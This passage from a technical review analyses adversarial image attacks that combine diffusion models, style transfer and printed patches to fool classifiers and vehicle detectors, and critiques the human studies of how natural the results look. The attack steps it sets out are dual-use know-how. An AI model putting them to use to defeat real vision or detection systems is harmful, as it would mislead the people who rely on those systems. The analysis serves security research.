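where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. The model can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. A technique called SDEdit starts from an existing picture instead, adds a moderate amount of noise and then removes it. The layout survives, but the model redraws the fine detail to look like the pictures it learned from. More noise means more redrawing.

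Defenders use the same procedure, which they call purification, to remove adversarial perturbations. When a is 0.98, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models commonly use. On that scale, a norm-bounded attack with a limit of 16 out of 255 changes each pixel by at most 0.13. The perturbation is no larger than the noise and often looks similar, so the model tends to remove both.

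### Diff-PGD step by step

Diff-PGD runs this cleaning procedure inside the attack. Each round has four steps:

1. Add noise to the current image x′ and remove it again, which gives a cleaned image D(x′).
2. Run D(x′) through the classifier and compute the loss for the correct class.
3. Pass the gradient back through the classifier and the denoising steps to x′.
4. Use this gradient for an ordinary PGD step on x′, which raises the loss and keeps every pixel within the limit ε.

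In symbols, with step size η,

x′ ← clip( x′ + η · sign(gradient of loss(D(x′))) )

The main tests use ten rounds, a step of 2 and a limit of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attack differs from ordinary PGD only in that the classifier receives D(x′) instead of x′. A change that the denoising removes can't affect the loss, so the gradient favours changes that survive. In the published examples, these changes are smoother than PGD's and follow the shapes in the photograph more closely.

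The attack produces a raw image x′, which stays within the norm bound but looks noisier, and a cleaned image D(x′), which looks more realistic. Xue and colleagues show the cleaned image as their result, but it may exceed the bound.

In untargeted white-box tests, Diff-PGD fooled a standard vision transformer on every image and a larger one, BEiT, on 99.6%. But passing gradients through a diffusion model is slow. Each image takes roughly 7 to 10 seconds and 18 to 20 gigabytes of memory on a single high-end graphics card. Treating the derivative of the denoising as a constant halves the time and cuts the memory to about 4 gigabytes. With this shortcut, the attack still fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, so white-box success doesn't depend on an exact gradient through the denoiser.

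### Adding a mask and a style

The masked version changes only a chosen region. After each denoising step, it replaces everything outside the mask with the original photograph, noised to the same level. The diffusion model therefore redraws the region in its real surroundings, which helps the edges match the rest of the picture. Xue and colleagues tried this on random squares covering 16% of the picture. In their examples, the squares blend in better than those from a masked PGD attack.

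The styled version applies ordinary style transfer first, then runs the masked attack on the result. During style transfer, the attacker minimises a Gram-matrix style loss and a content loss on VGG-19 features, with no adversarial loss. The attack's limit ε has to apply to changes from the styled picture, because a limit on changes from the original photograph would undo most of the styling.

The attack adds more noise to styled pictures than usual, going up two of ten levels toward pure noise instead of the standard three of 50. The extra redrawing lets the diffusion model repair faults left by the style transfer.

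Separating the stages also prevents the attacker from using the classifier's gradient to shape the style. AdvCam uses that gradient to help place the dark spots of a stain, whereas the staged attack finishes the stain first and then relies on smaller changes to fool the classifier. StyleFool had already used this order on video. With separate stages, the attacker no longer has to weigh a style loss against an adversarial loss, but still has to choose ε and the amount of noise, which both affect the attack's strength and the picture's appearance.

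### Evidence from pictures

Xue and colleagues compare the styled attacks from Diff-PGD and AdvCam only through example images, using some cases from the AdvCam paper and some of their own. AdvCam's images show digital artefacts, while Diff-PGD's look cleaner. In one case, the style reference shows only the door of a red car, which provides little style to transfer, and the diffusion model fills in plausible detail. The paper reports no success rate or human ratings for the styled attack.

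The comparison also changes two things at once. Diff-PGD separates the losses and cleans up the picture with a diffusion model, while AdvCam does neither. In three pairs of pictures from before and after the second stage, the cleaning visibly reduces artefacts from the style transfer itself, which suggests that it matters a great deal. To test the order alone, someone would have to use the same diffusion model with AdvCam's combined loss.

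The human survey covers only the plain attack. In it, 87 people saw ten sets of three pictures (an original, a PGD version and a Diff-PGD version) and were asked to mark every picture that looked realistic. They chose Diff-PGD's pictures more often than PGD's, but the result appears only as a chart.

The printed-patch test doesn't test the two-stage method either, because it drops the norm bound and minimises only the adversarial loss on the cleaned patch, averaged over random changes in size, position, brightness and background. The AdvCam patches in this comparison used content and smoothness losses as well as the adversarial loss. Xue and colleagues printed the patches on an ordinary inkjet printer and photographed them with a phone.

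| Object | Starting picture for the patch | Goal | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer mouse | Green apple | Any wrong class | Artichoke |
| Backpack | Cat | Yorkshire terrier | Yorkshire terrier |

They show ten more camera views of each object and describe the patches as robust, but report no success rate. The patches look smoother than those of AdvCam and the undisguised AdvPatch. The backpack was a fairly easy case, since a picture of a cat already resembles a terrier in having fur and a face.

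### Purification and transfer

For purification, there are numbers. Xue and colleagues made attacks on ResNet-50 with a limit of 16, put a diffusion-based purifier in front of five classifiers, and measured how often the attack still worked:

| Classifier behind the purifier | PGD | Diff-PGD, raw image | Diff-PGD, cleaned image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 35% | 88% | 72% |
| ResNet-101 | 18% | 38% | 36% |
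| ResNet-18 | 26% | 36% | 37% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20% | 32% | 36% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 17% | 28% | 36% |

The large lead on ResNet-50 is expected because Diff-PGD computes its gradient through the same kind of purifier used in the test, and PGD does not. The test's purifier was stronger than the attack's (five noise levels instead of two), which makes the test somewhat harder. On the other four networks, where the attack also has to transfer, the lead shrinks to between 10 and 20 points.

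Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. They added momentum to Diff-PGD, used the vision transformer ViT-B as the surrogate, and attacked a hardened Inception network. Without a purifier, the network misclassified 32.1% of the altered images and 6.8% of the unaltered ones. With a purifier, the figures were 27.4% and 15.4%. Purification therefore reduced the increase in errors caused by the attack from about 25 percentage points to 12, but it also made the network misclassify more unaltered images.

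Xue and colleagues report transfer without purification only in plots. At limits of 8, 16 and 32, images made on ResNet-50 fooled the same four other networks, all close relatives of ResNet-50, more often than PGD's did. Jiang and colleagues give exact figures for less similar networks, again using their momentum version and counting any misclassification as a success. From ResNet-50, the attack fooled five other convolutional networks on 55% to 79% of images, but two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, on only 30.3% and 26.5%. The average over nine unseen networks was 57.5% from ResNet-50 and between 40.9% and 50.0% from three other surrogates.

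They also found its perturbations noticeable. Its pictures scored 4.69 on an automatic measure of visual appeal, compared with 4.99 for the unaltered photographs. Momentum may have made the pictures worse, so these results don't directly contradict the survey, but they are a reason to doubt that using a diffusion model guarantees a natural look.

### A joint attack on vehicle detectors

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) optimise style and attack together in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. They attack an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. They train ControlNet, an add-on that steers an image generator with extra inputs, to repaint a vehicle so that the detector misses it. The new look comes either from the vehicle's immediate surroundings or from something typical of the scene, such as water for a boat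 on a lake.

Training begins with a style-only stage, in which the detector plays no part. One loss preserves the vehicle's pattern of light and dark, and another matches the average features of the vehicle to those of the reference area. When the style comes from the surroundings, a third loss keeps the background intact. In the next stage, these losses stay on and two more join them:

total loss = structure + α · style + β · background + λ · adversarial + γ · colour

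Fang and colleagues noticed that the model could shift the vehicle's colour to help the attack while hardly changing the style loss. Their colour loss therefore penalises differences in colour from the output of the style-only model. The colour shift is an example of the conflict that Xue and colleagues warn about, and the remedy adds another loss with its own weight to set. Fang and colleagues also found it useful to give the other losses larger weights than the adversarial one.

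They compared the result with AdvCam and Diff-PGD, replacing each method's adversarial loss with one for detectors. The table gives the average precision of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The score rises when the detector finds more vehicles with fewer false alarms, so a lower score means a stronger attack. COCO contains everyday photographs, and LINZ contains aerial pictures from New Zealand.

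| Pictures and source of style | Unaltered | AdvCam | Diff-PGD | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, surroundings | 85.6 | 64.7 | 61.1 | 15.0 |
| COCO, scene | 85.6 | 66.4 | 64.6 | 16.6 |
| LINZ, surroundings | 98.3 | 90.5 | 73.2 | 18.3 |
| LINZ, scene | 98.3 | 88.6 | 66.4 | 27.5 |

The new method takes 7 to 8 seconds per picture, compared with about 22 for AdvCam and 32 to 34 for Diff-PGD. The older attacks optimise each picture separately, for 1,000 steps in this test, whereas the trained ControlNet only has to generate the picture. The new method's time excludes training, which took between 22,000 and 35,000 steps over the two stages, so an attacker with only a handful of pictures would save no time.

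The new method's large lead is weak evidence for joint optimisation, because the method also has a trained generator and losses designed for vehicles. AdvCam and Diff-PGD were built for classifiers and could only take their style from a square patch. Comparing those two is more useful here. On LINZ, Diff-PGD, the staged attack, lowered precision by 17 to 22 points more than AdvCam, but on COCO the gap was under 4 points, and the results with a second detector were similar. Structural similarity to the original was almost the same for both attacks.

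Fang and colleagues also asked people which of the three methods best matched the reference area. When the style came from the surroundings, 53.1% of choices went to the new method, 36.5% to Diff-PGD and 10.4% to AdvCam. When it came from the scene, the shares were 85.3%, 11.7% and 3.0%. In both cases, people picked Diff-PGD more than three times as often as AdvCam. This supports Xue and colleagues better than the pictures they selected themselves, but the question was about matching a style, and Diff-PGD still had the advantage of using a diffusion model.

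Styling alone also did much of the damage on COCO. With the adversarial loss left out, precision fell to 67.2 with style from the surroundings and 65.1 with style from the scene, close to what AdvCam achieved with its adversarial loss. (The table with these figures seems to swap the two datasets in the rows for the full method, so they need some caution.)

### Testing the order itself

Fang and colleagues also trained a version that used all the main losses from the beginning, but it was unstable and matched the reference style less well. Early in training, the model often fails to draw a vehicle in the right place. The detector then finds nothing, so the adversarial loss is low, as it would be for a successful attack. People were also asked to choose the most natural aerial picture from the full two-stage method, the one-stage version and a version without the style loss. They chose the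 two-stage method 71.4% of the time.

This is good evidence for starting with style alone when the attacker trains a generator. It doesn't apply in the same way to AdvCam, which changes the pixels of a photograph that already shows the vehicle. It also doesn't support switching off the style loss once the attack begins, because Fang and colleagues keep it on.

Jiang and colleagues argue for separate stages on more general grounds. They say that joint optimisation leads to "reward hacking", meaning that the optimiser lets the picture deteriorate because this makes the classifier easier to fool. Their attack, APA, has no style reference. It first fine-tunes a diffusion model to reproduce the photograph reliably, even when the noisy starting point is disturbed. It then adjusts that starting point until the generated picture fools the surrogate.

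For comparison, they built a one-stage version that skips the fine-tuning and adds a penalty for moving away from the photograph. As they raised the weight of the penalty, similarity improved and attack success fell. They call this reward hacking, but any two competing goals would produce the same pattern. More importantly, their plot shows that the two-stage version gave a better combination of similarity and success. But the one-stage version also lacked the fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

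An attacker who uses a diffusion model doesn't have to work in separate stages. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffAttack, an early diffusion attack that combines the classifier's loss with two terms acting on the diffusion model's attention layers, one of which preserves the structure of the picture. Luo and colleagues think optimising style and attack together is beneficial, because they expect the style terms to spread the perturbation through the texture of the whole image and so make it depend less on the surrogate.

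### Searching among acceptable styles

An attacker can also restrict the search to pictures that already look right, so the optimisation needs only an adversarial loss. Irshad and colleagues train an image generator on 4,529 pictures of damaged and undamaged traffic signs, then try many of the kinds of damage it can produce and keep the one that comes closest to fooling the classifier. The style comes first, as Xue and colleagues recommend, but the classifier still influences what the damage looks like.

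Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CNCA*, do something similar with a text-to-image diffusion model and vehicle detectors. The attacker describes the camouflage in words, and the method adds a set of numbers to the encoded description. It adjusts only these numbers to fool the detector, keeping each between −τ and τ. A larger τ makes the attack stronger but lets the picture depart further from the description. In simulated driving scenes, the average precision of six detectors fell from 0.779 to 0.495, about the same as with the best earlier camouflage, which had no such restriction. Descriptions of natural objects gave slightly weaker attacks than abstract patterns, by about 0.03 in average precision.

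## Do the images look natural to people?

The papers on tAdv, AdvCam and the feature space attack all report that people mostly accepted the images when asked to judge them. But the questions and the way the images were shown differed between papers, so the scores can't be compared directly.

### tAdv in pairs

Bhattad and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Workers saw an altered picture and an unaltered photograph together for three seconds and had to pick the realistic one. The study used the same 200 images for every attack, with 600 pairs per attack, and at least ten workers judged each pair. Workers could do up to five rounds, and the study ignored anyone who finished in under 30 seconds. 598 workers completed at least one round.

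The preference score is the share of showings in which workers picked the altered picture, so 0.5 means they could not tell. tAdv scored 0.433 in its standard setting. The best version of cAdv, the colour attack, scored 0.476. Two norm-bounded attacks came out almost exactly at 0.5: BIM, a close relative of PGD, at 0.497 and CW, which searches for the smallest change that works, at 0.506. (Another table in the paper swaps these two scores, which makes no practical difference.)

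Bhattad and colleagues conclude that workers had a hard time telling the pictures apart, and they also make the much stronger claim that tAdv's changes are imperceptible.

### Could the workers tell?

With 600 pairs and ten workers for each, there were about 6,000 judgements. If everyone had guessed and all the judgements were independent, the standard error of the score would be

√(0.5 · 0.5 / 6000) ≈ 0.0065

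The tAdv score is 0.067 below 0.5, or about ten standard errors. Chance alone would practically never produce such a gap.

The judgements were not fully independent, though. One worker could judge many pairs, and ten or more workers judged each pair, so a picture with an obvious flaw could count against tAdv ten or more times. Answers that tend to agree carry less information than independent ones, so the real standard error is larger. Even in the extreme case where the ten answers on each pair counted as only one, there would be 600 answers and a standard error of 0.020, and the score would still be 3.3 standard errors below 0.5.

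The workers' taste in subjects is a bigger complication. They picked BIM's pictures of mergansers (a kind of duck) 75% of the time and its pictures of photocopiers only 27% of the time, although BIM's changes are faint. Bhattad and colleagues attribute this to a bias for some classes over others. Such a bias could affect the score only if the two pictures in a pair showed different subjects, so the pairs probably combined different photographs. That would also explain how 200 images produced 600 pairs. If so, some workers were choosing the subject they preferred, which pulled the average towards 0.5. A direct comparison with the original photograph might have given tAdv a lower score.

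Comparing tAdv with BIM class by class removes most of this bias, because both attacks used the same photographs. The class breakdown covers the three-round version of tAdv, which scored 0.425 overall.

| Class | BIM | tAdv | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.10 |
| Merganser | 0.75 | 0.58 | −0.17 |
| Nautilus | 0.44 | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| Hyena | 0.67 | 0.53 | −0.14 |
| Beacon | 0.48 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
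| Golf cart | 0.48 | 0.35 | −0.13 |
| Photocopier | 0.27 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Umbrella | 0.39 | 0.40 | +0.01 |
| Pretzel | 0.38 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Sandbar | 0.63 | 0.54 | −0.09 |

tAdv scored lower in nine of the ten classes, by 0.072 on average. Even with each class counted as a single observation, that average is 3.6 standard errors from zero. People do notice something about tAdv's pictures.

People don't often notice the alteration. If a worker spots the altered picture in a share d of the pairs and guesses in the rest, the score is (1 − d)/2. A score of 0.433 then means that workers spotted the tAdv image in about 13% of pairs, though the bias towards certain subjects may hide more. The alterations are therefore hard to notice in three seconds, but not imperceptible.

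### Is the change really large?

Bhattad and colleagues also wanted to show that people tolerate large changes that have the right structure. They loosened BIM's limit to make two versions with a larger maximum pixel change than tAdv in its standard setting, and repeated the study. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and the L₂ distance is apparently averaged over the pixels.

| Attack | Largest change to a pixel | L₂ distance | Preference score |
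|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ordinary | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.497 |
| tAdv, standard setting | 0.198 | 0.041 | 0.433 |
| BIM, enlarged | 0.21 | 0.118 | 0.355 |
| BIM, enlarged further | 0.347 | 0.119 | 0.332 |

tAdv scored far higher than BIM with about the same maximum pixel change, but the enlarged BIM's L₂ distance is nearly three times that of tAdv. By L₂ distance, tAdv is much closer to the ordinary BIM, which people could not detect at all. A straight line between the ordinary BIM and the first enlarged version gives a score of about 0.48 at tAdv's L₂ distance, which is higher than tAdv's own score. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that tAdv can change some pixels a lot without making the picture look as bad as one in which most pixels change that much.

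### AdvCam, one picture at a time

Duan and colleagues showed people one picture at a time, which is closer to how a passer-by would see a doctored sign. They made targeted attacks on 150 photographs from five ImageNet classes, using AdvCam, PGD with a limit of 16 out of 255, and the undisguised AdvPatch. On Mechanical Turk, 130 participants made 1,953 choices between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic".

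Participants judged AdvCam's images natural 80.7% of the time, PGD's 77.3% and AdvPatch's 19.0%. Duan and colleagues give margins of about 1.5 percentage points, which match the standard errors for about 650 independent choices per attack. Read that way, AdvCam's lead over PGD is only about 1.6 standard errors, too small to show that either attack's images look more natural. Duan and colleagues claim only that AdvCam is as stealthy as PGD, and the results support this.

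The AdvCam paper reports no score for unaltered photographs, so it is unclear how good AdvCam's 80.7% is. That score would be nearly perfect if people called 82% of ordinary ImageNet pictures natural, but if they called 98% natural, it would mean that AdvCam's changes make many pictures look unnatural. The task was also fairly easy for AdvCam, because the style reference was another picture of the same class.

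Duan and colleagues removed failed attacks before the study, leaving 122 pictures for AdvCam, 132 for PGD and 101 for AdvPatch. They call this a fair comparison, and it is reasonable to judge looks only when an attack works. But AdvCam raises its adversarial weight until it succeeds or reaches the maximum, so the 28 missing pictures all received the maximum weight and may well have looked worst. AdvCam loses its small lead over PGD if we multiply each attack's success rate by its score. This gives a rough estimate of how often each attack both worked and looked natural: 66% for AdvCam, 68% for PGD and 13% for AdvPatch.

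### The feature space attack and its rivals

Xu and colleagues also used pairs, but put each original beside its own altered version. They showed each of 50 pairs for three seconds, and ten people judged each pair after five practice trials. They repeated the study at several limits on the change of style, and 110 people took part. On average, people picked the altered picture 41.9% of the time. By the same formula as before, they spotted the change in about 16% of pairs, so Xu and colleagues' description of it as "largely imperceptible" is again somewhat generous.

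In further studies, people compared pictures from the feature space attack with pictures from other attacks. They preferred PGD's pictures by 60% to 40% in a test on a hardened classifier, where PGD succeeded less often than the feature space attack (58% against 88%). They preferred the feature space attack's pictures to those from the "semantic attack" of Bhattad and colleagues by 67% to 33%, and at least 67% preferred them to pictures made with Prabhu's method of stylising photographs.

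The name "semantic attack" is misleading here because it covers two attacks introduced by Bhattad and colleagues. The appendix by Xu and colleagues specifies the colour attack, cAdv, with eight colour clusters. The 67% is therefore not direct evidence about the other attack, tAdv.

This result also shows that scores from separate studies are a poor basis for ranking attacks. Against unaltered photographs, the same version of cAdv scored 0.476 in the study by Bhattad and colleagues, and the feature space attack scored 0.419 in its own study. Those scores suggest that cAdv should look more natural, but people who saw both preferred the feature space attack by two to one.

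### A stricter test

Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER because they thought earlier studies, including the one on tAdv, could not establish that an attack is imperceptible. Participants rate one picture at a time on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). For an attack to count as imperceptible, the average rating of altered pictures must be within 0.2 points of the average for real ones. Each person rates 50 real and 50 altered pictures, with six attention checks mixed in. Participants must first pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified pictures in at least five of six practice pairs.

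The tolerance of 0.2 comes from simulations. Fazlija and colleagues drew millions of random groups of 50 from the participants in their first three experiments. The average rating of real pictures varied between groups by up to about 0.2 in either direction, so a smaller gap could simply reflect who took part.

The choice of statistical test matters as much as the scale. An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that real and altered pictures get the same ratings. The fewer people a study asks, the less likely the test is to detect a real difference, so a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. Suppose ten people rate real pictures at 0.9 and altered ones at 0.5 on average, but their answers vary widely. The test may well find no significant difference, and a careless researcher could wrongly conclude that people can't tell the pictures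 apart.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the average ratings of real and altered pictures differ by more than 0.2, rather than that they are equal. The attack passes only if one test rules out that real pictures rate more than 0.2 higher and another rules out that altered pictures do. The analysis also accounts for the dependence between ratings that complicates the tAdv study, since each person rates many pictures and several people may rate the same one.

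Fazlija and colleagues ran six experiments with 346 participants. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. All were untargeted and had full access to a ResNet-50 hardened against small pixel changes.

| Attack | Type | Success rate | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
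| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the six methods passed the equivalence test. Too little data can also cause a failure, but these gaps are five to fourteen times the tolerance. Newer methods did not always produce more natural-looking images. SemanticAdv, the oldest and simplest of the six, only shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, but its gap was smaller than DiffAttack's.

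None of the six studies tested tAdv, AdvCam or any other attack that borrows texture from a second image. A seventh study comes closest. It tested the version of the feature space attack by Liu and colleagues, which changes channel means and standard deviations. The altered pictures averaged −0.52 and the real ones 0.49. This gap of 1.01 is the smallest in the project but still five times the tolerance. Only 108 of 2,966 attempts had fooled the hardened classifier, so the result covers a small and possibly unusual selection of pictures.

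The results for cAdv give a hint about tAdv. Fazlija and colleagues tested cAdv with four colour clusters and 50 colour hints. That version had scored 0.473 in the study by Bhattad and colleagues, but it was among the most obvious attacks in SCOOTER. The hardened classifier is probably one reason, because an attacker has to change a picture more to fool it. Participants were also told that unnatural colouring counts as a modification, and they spent about six seconds on each picture instead of three. A score near 0.5 in a quick comparison of pairs therefore doesn't mean that an attack would go unnoticed on closer inspection, and tAdv scored well below cAdv in that comparison. But most attackers would face viewers who are less alert to edits than these participants.

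SCOOTER also raises a new doubt about the AdvCam study. In SCOOTER's experiments with AdvPP and ACA, participants rated the real photographs lower than in the other four experiments. Images altered by AdvPP and ACA were harder to spot, which seems to have made people suspicious of every image. The opposite may have happened in the AdvCam study, where participants also saw AdvPatch's obvious patches, and a slightly odd texture could easily pass as natural by comparison.

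### What automatic scores miss

Human studies cost money (about £215 per attack for SCOOTER), so many researchers use software to score image quality instead. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACA and compared it with eight older attacks on five such scores. All five are computed without the original photograph, and a higher score means better quality.

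| Measure | Unaltered photographs | tAdv | Lowest of the other attacks | ACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIMA-AVA | 5.15 | 4.83 | 4.89 | 5.54 |
| HyperIQA | 0.667 | 0.525 | 0.597 | 0.691 |
| MUSIQ-AVA | 4.07 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 4.37 |
| MUSIQ-KonIQ | 52.66 | 44.71 | 47.24 | 56.08 |
| TReS | 82.01 | 67.07 | 71.88 | 85.11 |

tAdv came last on all five, although on MUSIQ-AVA the margin is tiny. This fits its fairly low preference score, but the ACA column is a reason for caution. ACA's pictures scored higher than real photographs on every measure, whereas SCOOTER's participants rated them almost two points lower. The settings differed, since SCOOTER's classifier was hardened, but that alone hardly explains such a reversal. Chen and colleagues offer a plausible reason themselves: developers often train these measures on collections that reward attractive, retouched pictures. A diffusion model can make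 a photograph prettier and less believable at the same time.

Other automatic measures did little better when Fazlija and colleagues compared them with the human ratings they had collected. A combined ranking from eight measures put Natural Color Fool first, although people had found its pictures the least real. The researchers also tested 15 measures that compare each altered picture with its original. The best of these was TOPIQ, but its correlation with human ratings was rarely above 0.3 and was slightly negative for cAdv.

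GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, worked better, and using it to rate an attack's pictures cost at most about five dollars. It flagged 89% to 95% of the pictures from four of the attacks as modified, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. It can screen out crude attacks, but it misses many of the pictures that people also find hardest to judge.

### Do Gram matrices match human perception?

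An attacker who lowers the style loss, an automatic measure of appearance, assumes that surfaces with similar Gram matrices also look similar to people. Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on this assumption.

In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 5,640 pictures of textures that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as "braided", "striped" and "bumpy". They computed Gram matrices with 12 convolutional networks, including VGG-19, and used an algorithm to sort the pictures into 47 groups by the distance between these matrices. Then they measured how much a picture's group reveals about its human category. A perfect match would give about 5.5 bits of information. The best network reached about 2.7, which is like narrowing 47 equally likely categories down to about seven.

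Gram matrices therefore capture part of what people see in a texture, and those from deeper layers generally capture more. Some of the missing half may come from the categories themselves, which depend on words as well as looks. A picture labeled "braided", such as one of a rug, may also have stripes. Simple grouping by distance can also overlook information that the matrices contain.

Using a more brain-like network did not seem to help. De Paolis and colleagues found no significant correlation between the quality of the grouping and Brain-Score, which rates how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. But with 12 networks, they could have detected only a strong correlation.

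De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, showed 51 people three greyscale textures for a fifth of a second and asked which was the odd one out. Two came from the same source, such as real photographs, and the third from another, such as the synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues. People's answers agreed well with the internal responses of three vision transformers, but not with those of VGG-19, the network that tAdv and AdvCam use to measure texture.

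The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VGG-19. De Paolis and colleagues averaged each transformer's responses over the whole picture, which discards position, but they describe no such step for VGG-19. If its responses kept their positions, two samples of the same gravel could count as very different because the stones lie in different places. A Gram matrix would avoid this problem. The textures in the human test also all came from the "braided" category, so the test doesn't show how well VGG-19 matches people's judgement of rust, bark or fur.

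## How do the loss weights trade strength against naturalness?

An attacker can usually fool a classifier more reliably by changing the picture more, but people then notice the change more easily. *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework* (2021) shows that, for pixel attacks, the success rate of every method in the comparison fell as the altered pictures became more similar to the originals. Attacks that borrow texture or style involve the same trade-off, and the weights in their loss functions largely determine the balance between strength and naturalness.

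### The weight as a price

AdvCam minimises a camouflage loss (style, content and smoothness together) plus λ times the adversarial loss. At a minimum, no small change to a pixel lowers the total any further, so

gradient of camouflage loss = −λ · gradient of adversarial loss

except at pixels that have already reached 0 or 255. The two losses pull equally hard in opposite directions. λ therefore works like a price: it is the amount of extra camouflage loss that the attacker will accept to lower the adversarial loss by one.

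Suppose changing a picture by an amount d gives a camouflage loss of d² and an adversarial loss of 6 − 2d. If the adversarial loss is weighted by λ, the total is lowest at d = λ.

| λ | Size of change | Camouflage loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | −2 |

As in AdvCam's targeted loss, a negative value means that the classifier scores the target class above the correct one. The attacker needs a λ just above 3. Each further gain in attack strength reduces naturalness more than the last, because the adversarial loss falls by 2 from row to row while the camouflage loss rises by 3, then 5, then 7.

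The pairs of losses in the table lie on a curve that *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) calls the adversarial frontier. A change is on the frontier if no other change has a lower value for one loss without a higher value for the other. The change with the lowest weighted sum is always on the frontier, because any change that improved one loss without worsening the other would have a lower sum.

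Some points on the frontier cannot be reached with any λ. Take three possible pictures with camouflage losses of 0, 6 and 10 and adversarial losses of 10, 6 and 0. The middle one is a reasonable compromise, but it has a lower total loss than the first only if λ is above 1.5, and a lower total loss than the third only if λ is below 0.67. An attacker who raises λ step by step will therefore jump from the first to the third. Minimising the adversarial loss under a fixed limit of 6 on the camouflage loss would find the middle picture.

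The frontier also measures naturalness by the camouflage loss rather than by human judgement. Lowering that loss makes a picture look more natural only to the extent that the loss matches what people see, and De Paolis and colleagues found that Gram matrices capture only part of what people see.

### What each loss leaves free

An attacker can most easily make changes that barely raise the camouflage loss. The style loss ignores position, so the optimiser can move the dark spots around within a stain. *A Sliced Wasserstein Loss for Neural Texture Synthesis* (2020) points out that Gram matrices also miss part of the distribution of features. Two pictures can have the same Gram matrix even if a channel responds very strongly in a few places in one and moderately in many places in the other. The paper proposes a loss that compares the full distributions by sorting the responses. An attacker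 who used it could no longer change the distribution without raising the loss, but could still move features around, because sorting also discards position.

The content loss takes position into account, but on higher layers it allows changes in fine detail. Gatys and colleagues tested this by reconstructing photographs from the responses of a single layer. Reconstructions from low layers were almost perfect, while those from higher layers kept the objects and their arrangement but lost the exact pixel values.

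The content loss can also conflict directly with the attack. If the attacker measures content using the classifier under attack, an image that perfectly matches the original at one layer would give all later layers the same input, and the classifier would return its original prediction. A successful attack on that classifier must therefore leave some content loss. If the attacker uses a separate feature extractor, as Duan and colleagues allow, the classifier could still misclassify an image whose content matches perfectly.

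The smoothness loss penalises only differences between neighbouring pixels. In a flat row of 100 pixels, brightening the whole row by 20 adds nothing to the loss within the row. Brightening only the right half adds 20, and so does a gradual rise of 20 from one end to the other. Brightening every second pixel by 20 adds 1,980. The loss therefore discourages speckle but does little to prevent large blotches.

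### Does counting explain the freedom?

The first layer of VGG-19 has 64 channels, so its Gram matrix has 64 · 65 / 2 = 2,080 distinct entries. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With so few constraints, very many different pictures can share the same first-layer matrix, which seems to explain why an attacker has freedom to change the picture.

However, the argument fails once the loss covers more layers. The ordinary Gram matrices of the five layers that tAdv uses have 305,888 distinct entries, about twice the number of pixel values. The cross-layer matrices that tAdv compares instead have 434,176, nearly three times the number of pixel values. By the same reasoning, they should leave the attacker almost no freedom.

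Counting the numbers in a texture description is misleading partly because many of them are redundant. Gatys and colleagues cut their description from about 852,000 numbers to 177,000 with hardly any visible loss of quality. They then kept only the 64 main directions of variation in each of five layers, which left about 10,000 numbers, and the textures still looked much the same.

The loss would not fully determine the image no matter how many Gram matrix entries it compared. For example, shifting a texture sideways by 16 pixels, the grid spacing in the deepest of the five layers, changes nearly every pixel value but leaves all the Gram matrices the same, apart from edge effects.

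### Why a near match is enough

The attacker can depart slightly from the target style because the camouflage loss is almost flat near its minimum. In the example with d², a change of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the camouflage loss but lowers the adversarial loss by 0.2. This works even if only one picture matches the style perfectly. Small changes across thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the classifier's scores, as in the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues. Only an infinite weight on the camouflage terms would restrict the attacker to changes that don't increase the camouflage loss.

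The balance of gradients describes tAdv less well, because tAdv normally stops before it reaches a minimum. It has no content loss to keep the image close to the original photograph, so it relies on taking only a few steps. Stopping early has much the same effect as penalizing distance from the photograph, but the attacker controls it through the number of steps instead of a weight.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) varies the number of steps in a newer attack that alters an autoencoder's compressed code for a picture. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, every increase in steps raised the average success rate on unseen networks, but image quality gradually declined on two automatic measures.

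### When more style weight gives less style

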